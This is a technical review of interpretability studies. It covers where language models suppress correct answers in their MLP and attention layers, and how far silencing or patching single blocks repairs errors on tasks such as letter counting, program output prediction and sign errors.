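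The probe may find the true count in both models, so a readable count does not distinguish them. It read the true count slightly more often in Gemma 2 27B than in Qwen2.5-32B, yet the fix worked much less well in Gemma. Ait Hou and colleagues could change some of Gemma's answers another way, by adding the difference between its average residual stream for the true count and its average for the count it wrote. This method requires knowing the right answer. It repaired up to 28 percent of the errors, but it cut accuracy from 100 to 35 percent on lists the model had counted correctly.

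Even models of similar size can use different components to get the right answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied the same search for attention heads to three models with about 1 billion active parameters. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 points in OLMoE 1B-7B.

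Han and colleagues found similar variation in the errors caused by rewording maths problems. Activation patching repaired 72 percent of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 5 percent in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Causes can also differ within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identified the components used for different versions of the same task and compared 136 pairs of versions. In seven pairs, neither version's components explained the model's behaviour on the other.

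Errors can arise in similar places across models even when the same fix does not transfer between them. Karim and colleagues found late MLP blocks moving answers towards the wrong word in three model families. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports that 70 to 100 percent of the clear sign errors peaked in the last quarter of the network in each of five models and two tasks. But subtracting the minus direction changed between 4 and 93 percent of held-out minus signs, depending on the model and task.

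The late layers in that study behave differently between models. In Qwen2.5-72B, one late layer pushes towards a minus even when the model writes a plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, one strengthens whichever sign the model is already going to write. A map of where the sign appears would not show this difference.

A less demanding kind of transfer would use one model's results to guide the search in another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method that learns which components of a larger model correspond to the important ones in a smaller model. The method worked for several pairs of models but less well for harder pairs. A similar method might suggest which MLP blocks to silence first, though the experimenter would still need to test them.

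### Larger and newer models

No published study seems to have investigated recognition–generation failures by silencing whole MLP blocks in an open model larger than Gemma 4 31B. Ait Hou and colleagues include models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but only to compare their answers and train probes.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* intervenes on models of that size, but removes only the part of an MLP output along the sign direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, doing this at one layer reduced the wrong sign's lead on integration problems by up to 3.5 logits, from an average of 14.6. The weak single-layer results in the other models do not show that silencing a whole block would fail, since the rest of the block's output remained. For a 675-billion-parameter Mistral model, the paper reports only logit-lens readings, because the interventions would have taken too much computation.

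For a model with 80 layers, 40 failures and 100 healthy questions, a full sweep would take about 11,000 runs, which should be feasible for single-token answers at around 70 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models have several MLPs in each layer, so the test could silence them together or one at a time. OLMoE 1B-7B, for example, has 64 per layer and uses eight for each token. Silencing all 64 together would be closest to the existing tests. Silencing one at a time could locate an error more precisely but would require up to 64 times as many runs.

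## Where in the network the correct answer is suppressed

Li and colleagues found their repairing blocks well before the end of the network. Researchers using other tasks and methods disagree about which layers and components suppress the right answer. Datta and colleagues point to the last one or two layers of models that miscount letters. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, attributed more wrong predictions about short Python programs to attention than to MLP blocks. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a model that answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and could correct the error only through attention in the first third of the network.

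### Reported locations

The table gives each location as the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. "Pushing" refers to the two-way test described earlier.

| Study | Model and task | Component | Layer | Depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, PIQA | MLP | 10 of 24 | 42% | Silencing |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B pruned, PIQA | MLP | 20 of 32 | 63% | Silencing |
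| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, PIQA | MLP | 18 of 28 | 64% | Pushing |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | MLP | 20 of 28 | 71% | Silencing, pushing |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, PIQA | MLP | 28 of 36 | 78% | Pushing |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | MLP | 29 | – | Silencing, pushing |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | MLP | 39 | – | Silencing, pushing |
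| Datta and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, counting letters | Attention and MLP | Last two of 36 | 94–100% | Logit lens |
| Datta and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, counting letters | MLP | Last of 28 | 96–100% | Logit lens |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, program output | Attention more often than MLP | 22 of 28 (median) | 79% | Logit lens, partial removal |
| Sandoval | Llama-3.1-8B, 9.8 or 9.11 (error visible) | Whole stream | 25 of 32 | 78% | Logit lens |
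| Sandoval | Llama-3.1-8B, 9.8 or 9.11 (error repaired) | Attention | 10 of 32 | 31% | Patching |

Li and colleagues do not report how many layers their models have. Depths for their Qwen and Llama models are calculated from the published layer counts, and the Gemma 4 blocks are identified only by layer number. A depth can shift by up to four percentage points depending on whether a paper numbers its layers from zero or one.

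The locations closest to the output all come from the logit lens. Those locations include 85 to 93 percent depth for the repeated-word counting errors and the last quarter of the network for most of the sign errors. The blocks found by silencing lie between 42 and 71 percent depth in the cases where we know their depth.

The methods themselves could produce this difference. The logit lens tends to favour late blocks, while silencing may favour earlier ones. Silencing a middle block can change what every later block does, whereas silencing the last MLP removes only what that block adds directly. Silencing therefore has more ways to correct the answer in the middle layers.

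Two models appear in both sets of results. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues repaired answers to science questions at layer 20, while Datta and colleagues saw letter counts go wrong in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding locations are layer 28 and the last two layers. The studies used different tasks and different methods, so we can't tell which difference explains why the locations differ. Silencing each MLP block in turn on the letter-counting prompts would help, as would logit-lens readings of Li and colleagues' failures.

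### Letter counting

Datta and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. They tested six base models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. The 10,000 prompts were split equally among words in which the letter occurs once, twice or three times. The base models were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would give.

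Qwen and Gemma models reached this score by answering "1" to nearly everything, while Llama models reached it by spreading their answers almost evenly over the three counts. Instruction tuning changed the pattern of answers more than the accuracy. Most tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and were right about 40 percent of the time.

Linear probes could recover the correct letter count. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe on some words and tested it on others, so it could not rely on memorized words. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers of every model, and the count was readable whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, accuracy was consistently below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information is apparently lost between the word and the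 answer position, and no change to the last layers would restore it.

To find where the right count loses, they used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. They tracked the gap

Δp = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer)

before and after each attention and MLP block. An increase in the gap counts as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, attention in the same layer by only 0.2, and the second-last MLP by almost nothing. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

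Even on these figures, no single block accounts for half of the 21 points in Qwen. An error caused mostly by one MLP would more likely be found in Llama than in Qwen.

A weakness of this measure is that the gap between two probabilities can widen while their ratio stays the same. Suppose the wrong count is 2.7 times as likely as the right one (a logit margin of −1), and the two together hold 30 percent of the probability before the last layer. The gap is then 14 points. If the last layer moves probability from other words to these two digits, so that they hold 90 percent, the gap grows to 42 points although the margin has not changed.

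Something like this may have happened in Qwen. Datta and colleagues also report that the last layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points, while attention and the MLP in that layer widened the gap between that answer and the correct count by only 17. If both figures describe the same prompts, the probability of the correct count must have risen by about 13 points in the layer said to suppress it. In Llama the figures are 7 and 7.7, so the probability of the correct count would have barely changed.

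The choice of prompts also makes suppression more likely to appear late. The researchers looked only at wrong answers and measured the gap between the model's final answer and the correct one, so the gap had to finish above zero. If the lens gives neither digit much probability until late in the network, the late layers must produce most of the increase in the gap. The logit margin would be a better measure here, and taking the same readings on correctly answered prompts would show whether these layers also widen the lead of right answers.

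They did use the logit margin for activation patching. They copied one component's output from a clean prompt into a corrupted one with a different word or letter, and measured how much of the difference this restored:

share restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of its two strongest competitors. No attention head stood out as carrying the count to the answer position, and the heads that helped were scattered over many layers. One head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently made things worse, with a restored share of about −10 to −15 percent. The paper says this head is in the final layer, layer 32, but the model has 36 layers, so either the number or the description is wrong. The patching used only clean prompts on which the correct count was ahead, so it did not examine the failures directly.

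Datta and colleagues did not attempt a repair, and they acknowledge that probing and patching may not give a complete causal picture. Their results make the last layers good candidates for silencing, but the evidence points to a single MLP more strongly in Llama than in Qwen.

### Reversals in program prediction

Chen and colleagues asked models for the output of short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. At each layer, they tested the residual stream at the last token in two ways. They used a linear probe to check whether the correct digit could be read from the stream. They also copied the stream into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, then ran the remaining layers to see whether the model itself could still recover the digit from it.

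The researchers call a case overprocessed if both readings are right at some layer but the final answer is wrong. The model had the answer in a usable form and then lost it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, between 14 and 36 percent of cases were overprocessed, depending on the type of program. Some of these may be lucky readings at a single layer. When the researchers required both readings to be right for three layers in a row, about a quarter of all the cases that had passed the single-layer test no longer passed.

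They looked for the point of reversal in 84 overprocessed cases with a wrong digit as the answer, and in 82 of them found a layer from which the wrong digit stayed ahead until the end. Sixty-five of these reversals occurred in the last six layers, 22 to 27, and 17 occurred earlier. They compared what attention and the MLP had added at the layer of each reversal, and attributed 53 reversals to attention and 29 to the MLP.

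This count shows which block pushed harder at one layer, not whether the error depended on it. The researchers therefore removed part of a block's output, namely the part along the direction

d = γ ⊙ (u_wrong − u_right)

where u_wrong and u_right are the output-matrix rows of the two digits, and γ holds the scaling factors of the final normalization. This takes away the block's direct contribution to the margin and leaves the rest of its output in place. The table converts their percentages into numbers of repaired answers.

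| Reversals | Number | Repaired through attention | Repaired through the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to attention | 53 | 9 | 5 |
| Attributed to the MLP | 29 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 82 | 11 | 13 |

Removing a random direction repaired no answers. The attribution is somewhat informative, since each group of errors was repaired more often by changing the component it was attributed to. But removing attention's contribution repaired slightly fewer answers overall, even though nearly twice as many reversals were attributed to attention. At layers 22 and 23, where all 32 reversals were attributed to attention, removing its contribution repaired only one. At least 58 of the 82 errors remained under both interventions. Chen and colleagues conclude that several late layers write the competing answer together.

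They repeated the attribution in 16 models and kept the 12 in which the logit lens at the last layer matched the model's output at least 90 percent of the time. Attention accounted for about two thirds of the reversals in the Qwen2.5 base models and about half in the Qwen2.5-Coder models, but for only 13 percent in two Llama models and 25 percent in a DeepSeek model. This matches the letter-counting results, where Qwen's late attention contributed as much as its last MLP and Llama's contributed almost nothing. These two studies agree more closely than any other pair discussed here, though both rely on the logit lens.

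Li and colleagues found that silencing attention repaired a smaller share of failures in their Qwen case than in their two Llama cases, so their silencing results do not show the same split.

### Suppression spread over many components

The answer a model rejects can lose support without any one block being responsible. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that had to say whether a goal was short-term, such as cooking dinner for the family, or long-term, such as becoming a top chef in the city. The researchers took 160 pairs of prompts that the model classified correctly and copied outputs from one run of a pair into the other. They were looking for suppression of the wrong option, so the experiment concerns how a model gets an answer right.

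The researchers had suspected that the MLP blocks in layers 28 to 35 caused the wrong option's late loss of support, but the MLP blocks that had an effect mostly raised the right option. Attention blocks did too, usually by at least four times as much as they lowered the wrong one. For one of the two answers, the MLPs at layers 27 and 28 slightly raised the wrong option. The researchers attribute the wrong option's late loss of support to many small contributions from both kinds of block.

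The result also depended on which tokens the researchers patched. At the last token, the MLPs with the clearest effects were in layers 27, 28 and 31. When they patched all 34 tokens of the prompt together, MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and layer 18 were among the most important. Patching only the last token could miss these earlier blocks.

Earlier work had found both suppression that was spread out and suppression concentrated near the end of the network. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) examined Llama 2 when the prompt forbade it to give the correct answer to a factual question. Out of more than a thousand components, about 35 were jointly enough to suppress the answer. Because the prompt asked for suppression, the same components may not be involved when a model simply gets a question wrong. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that units which lower the probability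 of particular tokens become much more common in the last layers of GPT-2. These units are part of how the model handles ordinary text, so suppression late in a network is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Late layers also rescue answers

Late layers can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Deng's *Wrong Before Right* (2026) examined 17 models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some questions that the models answered correctly showed a dip, in which the model favoured a wrong answer partway through the network and the late layers restored the right one.

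Questions with large dips were three to seven times as likely to change from right to wrong when Deng compressed late layers, dropped blocks or pruned whole structures from the model. The dip did not predict which answers changed when he stored the weights with less precision, so these questions are not just fragile in general and seem to depend on what the late layers add. Selectively removing late-layer contributions also supported this explanation.

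Logit-lens results from only the questions a model gets wrong can make its late layers look like suppressors of correct answers, even if those layers correct more answers than they spoil. Late layers may reverse the leading answer on many questions, helping on some and hurting on others, but the helpful reversals end in correct answers, so this sample excludes them. Finding out whether late layers help or hurt overall would require counting reversals in both directions on a full set of questions.

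In one example from the program-prediction study, late MLPs helped the same model whose late layers caused reversals. Chen and colleagues compared programs written as a loop with programs that spell out the same steps line by line. For programs that update two variables together, the late MLPs added more support for the right digit in the loop version. For 70 line-by-line programs that the model got wrong, the researchers copied in the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the matching loop. This closed 83 percent of the difference in the right digit's logit and corrected 13 of the 70 answers. Copying attention output at layer 26 or MLP output from an unrelated program corrected none.

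Rescue may also help explain why silencing the layer 20 MLP repaired so many failures in Li and colleagues' pruned Llama-3.1-8B. In the intact model, that block might push towards the same wrong answers while later layers compensate. If pruning weakened the later layers, the errors would appear in the output, and silencing layer 20 would remove their source. No one has tested this. A reasonable first test would be to silence the same block in the intact model and measure the margin after each layer in both versions.

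### Where an error is visible, where it arises and where it can be repaired

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly gives 9.11 as larger than 9.8 when the prompt has the form "Q: … A:", but answers correctly when the question stands alone and ends in "Answer:". Sandoval examined both runs with the logit lens. They looked similarly uncertain until layer 25, where "9", the first token of the right answer, became the most likely token in the run that ended correctly. In the other run, "9" had a probability of only 0.3 percent at that layer, and the most likely token was "both".

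Copying the whole residual stream from the good run into the bad one at layer 25, the natural place to intervene, produced gibberish. Sandoval then copied only the attention output, one layer at a time. At layer 10 the model gave the right answer. Layers 6 to 9 left the error in place or gave unclear answers, and from layer 11 on the error returned. Copying only the MLP output at layer 10 had no effect. Copying attention output from the bad run into the good run made the good run fail.

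The evidence for this repair is narrow. All 1,000 reported successes in 1,000 trials came from the same question at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely token, so the repeated trials add little. The question-and-answer form caused the error for two of five pairs of numbers, and the intervention repaired only one of the two. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never work. Nothing in the architecture gives even and odd head numbers different roles, so this finding in particular needs replication. Still, this one case shows that an error can first become readable 15 layers after the place where a patch corrects it.

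A logit-lens reading changes from right to wrong at the layer where a running sum of contributions crosses zero, and that layer need not have contributed more than the others. Suppose the correct answer's margin is +1.0 after layer 20 and each of the next five layers subtracts 0.3. The wrong answer takes the lead at layer 24, and the final margin is −0.5. Silencing any one of the five layers raises the final margin only to −0.2, so the answer remains wrong. Chen and colleagues' rule for finding reversals would pick layer 24 here, which may be one reason why their removals repaired so few answers.

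The lens may also miss the cause. An early attention block can carry over the wrong information without raising the logit of any answer, and a late MLP can turn that information into a wrong digit. The lens then shows a drop at the late MLP, although that block may have processed a bad input correctly. Silencing the late MLP would remove the wrong digit but not supply the right one, whereas correcting the attention output could do both.

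An intervention's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. The information must already have reached the token positions that the intervention changes, and the later layers must still be able to use the altered stream. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found a similar gap in a related experiment. Layer 26 was where a probe could best read whether the model favoured a short-term or long-term option, but adding a vector to the stream changed the preference most at layers 19 to 22.

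Chen and colleagues found that timing also matters for restoring a lost answer. In overprocessed cases, they took the stream from the layer where both readings were first right and mixed it into the stream a few layers later, at 30 percent strength. Mixing it in two layers later corrected 48 percent of the answers, averaged over the six types of program, and the rate generally fell with longer delays. The same mixing also made 4 to 40 percent of the correct answers used as controls wrong.

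The effect of a component can also depend on later blocks. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) held the outputs of the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 fixed while changing attention heads, and found that the larger effect of one selected head depended on changes in those outputs. So a successful intervention on attention does not mean that attention alone determines the answer.

We know that intervening on Li and colleagues' blocks works, but we don't know at which layer the lens would show the wrong answer starting to score higher than the correct one.

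### A learned default, general damping or a faulty computation

If a block lowers the right answer's score on a set of failures, it could be adding a default answer that the model learned to give to such prompts. It could be damping whichever answer is ahead, as McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs do in factual recall. Or it could be doing a computation that usually helps but goes wrong on these questions. The table gives the predictions of each explanation.

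| Reading | Wrong answers | Silencing the block on healthy questions | Replacing its output with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned default | Mostly the same one or two | Breaks answers where the default is right | Leaves most errors, since the mean contains the default |
| General damping | Whatever was close behind | Breaks few and widens the lead of right answers | Repairs many errors |
| Faulty computation | Depend on the question | Breaks answers that need the computation | Repairs many errors |

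The predictions for mean replacement assume that the default is similar on every prompt and that the other two effects vary with the question.

When counting letters, Qwen and Gemma answer "1" whatever the word, which looks like a default. Datta and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary text, where a letter usually occurs once in a word. On words where "1" is correct, the blocks that supposedly suppress the correct answer would support it. General damping is a poor explanation here, because the last layer makes the leading answer more likely. Llama's answers are evenly spread, so they do not fit a single default. The paper calls this a strategy, but that may overstate how structured the answers are, since they are close to guesses.

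*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a study of short-term and long-term goals, gives some support to two of the readings. The model answered "short" in all 15 of its clear misclassifications, and it took two to four more layers to suppress a wrong "short" than a wrong "long". A default towards "short" would explain both results. But when the researchers patched all tokens, the last layer's MLP reduced the right answer's lead in both directions, which is closer to damping. This effect was small, and the paper does not rule out that the final normalization causes the last layer's unusual results.

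A faulty computation seems most plausible for some of the program errors. When Chen and colleagues increased the arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of overprocessed cases rose from 25 to 48 percent, while the right digit became readable at about the same depth. A fixed default would not obviously become stronger with more arithmetic. However, longer calculations may leave the right digit with a smaller lead, so that a default or damping of constant strength would reverse more answers. Comparing programs with equal margins just before the reversal would separate the two explanations.

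In Li and colleagues' six cases, silencing the block broke at most 12 percent of correct answers, and none of 150 in the pruned Llama model. Most questions of the same type therefore do not seem to need whatever the block computes, so it is unlikely to be essential to the whole task. The breakage rates do not distinguish a default that is seldom right from damping, because silencing either would break few answers. The easiest next test would be to replace the block's output with its mean over a balanced set of prompts.

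## When silencing one block does not restore the answer

Even in Li and colleagues' six cases, between 8 and 32 percent of the failures stayed wrong after they silenced the chosen MLP block, and in some other studies most or all failures did. Another wrong answer may replace the one the block supported, or the error may come from several blocks at once. Later layers may also make up for the missing output, or zeroing the block may disturb them enough to cause a new error. Any of these could explain why one fix hardly worked for list counting in Gemma 2 27B. In the pruned Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, silencing either of two blocks repaired most failures.

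### One wrong count replaced by another

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* gives an example of an error that changes without going away. Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times, asked how many times the word appeared, and told them to reply with only the number. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

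Venkatesh then trained linear probes to predict the list length from the last token's residual stream, using 13 lists of 3 to 15 apples and testing each list with a probe trained on the other 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, the predictions explained over 99 percent of the variation in length at every layer after the embedding. Around layers 8 to 11, they were off by 0.09 to 0.25 words on average. The average error was larger for lists of different words, at 0.29 to 0.52, although the model could count ten different words correctly and got the lists of apples wrong.

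This is weaker evidence of counting than it looks. Each "apple" is one token, so a longer list also makes the prompt longer, and the probe may be detecting the last token's position rather than the model's count of the words.

Based on the logit lens, the MLP at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B seemed to be the block that writes "8". Venkatesh replaced that block's output with zeros for six list lengths.

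| Words in the list | Answer of the intact model | Answer with layer 14 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

With the block silenced, every answer is wrong, including the one for the eight-word list, which was right before silencing. We would expect this from the lens for most of these lists, since 12 was the leading number just before the block at every length.

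The list of twelve words is more surprising because 12 was the right answer there. It was ahead before layer 14, and that layer's MLP block replaced it with 8. With the block silenced, the model answered 16, even though this looked like an ideal case for repair from the lens readings alone. Something after layer 14 must have produced the 16.

Venkatesh calls layer 14 a necessary component of an error that is partly distributed. "Necessary" is too strong when there are nine to eleven words, because the model still answered 8 with the block silenced. The block may have contributed to the error there, but we can't tell without the logit margin, which the study gives only for the larger Llama model.

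### How the score and the replacement value change the verdict

Venkatesh silenced the layer 26 MLP in Llama-3.2-3B by replacing its output either with zeros or with its mean output on prompts that list ten different words. The margin columns show how much the correct count's logit rose relative to the wrong count's.

| Words in the list | Answer, zeros | Answer, mean | Margin gain, zeros | Margin gain, mean |
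|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.75 | 2.62 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 2.38 | 5.88 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 | 5.00 | 5.88 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 | 1.50 | 1.88 |

The intact model answers 14 for lists of ten or more words, so the last four rows are the errors to repair. Both interventions improved the margin in all four. Silencing the block with zeros stopped the model from answering 14 in one case, and using the mean did so in three. Only the mean produced a correct count, and only for the eleven-word list.

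Even that repair is doubtful. The intact model answers 11 for prompts with ten different words, and the replacement output comes from those prompts, so the 11 may come from the replacement itself. That can't explain the whole column, though, because the answers with the mean rose with the length of the list. They were never off by more than one, while the answers with zeros were off by up to four. A score based on distance from the true count would make replacement with the mean look nearly successful.

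For ten words, we can also check whether later layers undid the intervention. The block directly contributed 1.75 logits to the lead of 14 over 10, and zeroing it moved the margin 2.25 logits toward 10. Because the shift was slightly larger than the block's direct contribution, compensation by later layers does not seem to be the reason for the failure. The lead of 14 was larger than this one block could account for. The MLP at layer 22 also writes 14, so a natural next step would be to silence both blocks together.

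Changing the prompt worked better than changing the network. When Venkatesh separated the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars, Llama-3.2-3B gave the correct answer, 10. The contribution of layer 26 also changed direction. It had favoured 14 by 1.75 logits, but with the separators it favoured 10 by between 2.1 and 4.1. The block's output depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so the same block can help produce the error in one format and support the right answer in another. Calling it a suppressor of correct counts would therefore be misleading.

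In Llama-3.2-1B, no separator helped. Replacing "apple" with the digit 1 or 0 did produce the right count, though the digit 7 produced 9.

Each row in these two tables comes from a single prompt. Venkatesh ran the behavioural tests with ten random seeds, but the models always chose the most likely token, so the seeds could not affect the results. A few prompts listing apples show that an error can persist in this way after a block is silenced, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

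### Errors that several blocks produce together

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* shows how much of a model one may have to remove before a wrong answer weakens. It studies sign errors in two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. The researchers replay the model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measure that sign's lead over the alternative in logits. They test attention heads one at a time, then compare removing single MLP layers with removing five late ones together.

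The intervention removes only the sign direction from an MLP's output. The layers were chosen on one set of errors, and the effects below were measured on another.

| Model | Task | Errors | Strongest single layer | Five layers together | Average of 40 random sets | Signs changed: five layers (random sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Determinant | 126 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 (5.5) |
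| Llama-3.3-70B | Determinant | 192 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 (11.5) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Determinant | 142 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 (4.0) |
| Phi-4-14B | Determinant | 150 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 (3.4) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Determinant | 147 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 (2.1) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Integration | 73 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 | 5 (0.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Integration | 21 | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 | 1 (0.1) |
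| Mistral-Small-24B | Integration | 70 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 | 2 (1.3) |
| Phi-4-14B | Integration | 77 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 4 (5.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Integration | 26 | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 | 0 (0.0) |

The middle columns give the average change in the wrong sign's lead. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, removing five layers together lowered that lead more than removing any one of them, and none of the 40 random sets of five layers had as large an average effect. The Qwen result for integration is still weak, because only 2 of its 26 errors individually showed a larger change than they did under the random sets.

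Removing a single layer had a large effect only in Llama (layer 79), and even there, removing all five layers more than doubled the effect.

Reducing the wrong sign's lead does not always correct the answer. In Llama's integration errors, the lead fell from 14.6 to 7.5 logits, but the sign changed in only 1 of 21. The highest share of changed signs after the removal from all five layers was 21 percent, in Llama's determinants. In Mistral, the average lead on determinants barely moved, but 11 signs changed, compared with 4 for random sets. The wrong sign had only a small lead in those cases to begin with.

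The paper describes the gap between the effects of silencing single layers and silencing the whole group as redundancy, in which the remaining layers compensate when one is missing. Most of its results can be explained without redundancy. In Llama's integration errors, silencing the two strongest layers one at a time lowered the lead by 3.46 and 2.62 logits. These add up to 6.08, most of the 7.09-logit drop from silencing all five.

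If the layers' effects add up, the effect of removing five layers cannot exceed the strongest layer's effect plus four times the second strongest. For Qwen's determinants, this limit is 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14, and the observed effect was 2.52, so the layers may compensate for each other a little. In the other nine rows, the joint effect stays within the limit, so the error could be a sum of small contributions, and removing the largest contributors until the margin changes sign could repair it.

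Phi-4 does not fit any of this. Removing the chosen five layers lowered the lead by 0.19 logits on determinants, while removing random sets of layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. It looks as though either the chosen layers were the wrong ones or disturbing Phi almost anywhere weakens the sign more than removing this direction does. Without the random sets, one might have concluded that nothing late in Phi affects the sign.

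The researchers tried larger interventions on Phi than on the other models. Replacing the contributions of its 15 highest-ranked layers with their means lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 logits on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integration. Removing the sign direction from selected MLPs while also zeroing selected attention heads lowered the lead much more, by 6.7 and 7.1 logits. This still changed no signs, because the wrong sign had been ahead by about 20 logits. Attention may account for some of the difference between the two interventions, since the earlier steps had tested Phi's heads only one at a time.

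### Later layers that make up for a removed one

McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer can make another contribute more, and they call this the Hydra effect. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its outputs on other prompts, then measured every later layer's direct contribution to the token that the intact model ranked first.

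In the paper's examples, the attention layer at layer 20 contributed more after an earlier attention layer, such as the one at layer 18, was removed. Late MLPs normally lower the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less once an attention layer supporting that token was gone. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the removed layer's direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variation in how much the later layers restored. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLPs.

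The Chinchilla model showed the effect even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected dropout of causing the effect, because it might teach a network to work without the missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why a removal with no effect is hard to interpret. Suppose a component contributes x to the output and later layers contribute f. Removing the component can leave the output unchanged in two ways:

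erasure: f = −x, so the output is 0 with or without the component

self-repair: f = 0 while the component works, and f equals the missing amount when it doesn't

Under erasure, the component had no effect on the output, whereas under self-repair it was responsible for the output even though removing it doesn't change the output.

The experiments tested the model's leading answer on facts it recalls correctly. Later layers have no information about which answer is correct, so they could restore a wrong answer in the same way. In the invented example from the start, silencing the block would raise the margin from −0.5 to +1.5 if nothing else changed. If later layers offset 70 percent of that gain, the margin would rise by only 0.6, to +0.1. With a starting margin of −1.0, the same rise would leave the answer wrong.

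Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text, removing single attention heads instead of whole layers. They define

self-repair = change in the final logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the right token and removing it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, especially for heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss, so that removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's logit. A few prompts are therefore not enough to judge whether a network compensates for a particular block.

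Applying this formula to the sign errors suggests that Phi-4 compensates for at least one head. The head contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign on determinants, more than any of Phi-4's MLP layers, but zeroing it lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46. Later computation, or the change in normalisation, apparently made up for about 84 percent of the head's contribution. When the researchers repeated the test, the 0.46 drop did not reappear.

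Part of self-repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit + change in direct contribution)

Suppose a token has a logit of 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If S / S′ is 1.02, removing the head gives a logit of 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because the measurements vary so much.

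This rescaling matters less for a repair rate than for a logit. It multiplies both candidates' logits by the same factor, so it can change the size of the margin but not which answer is ahead. If a wrong answer stays ahead after silencing, the final normalisation cannot be the cause.

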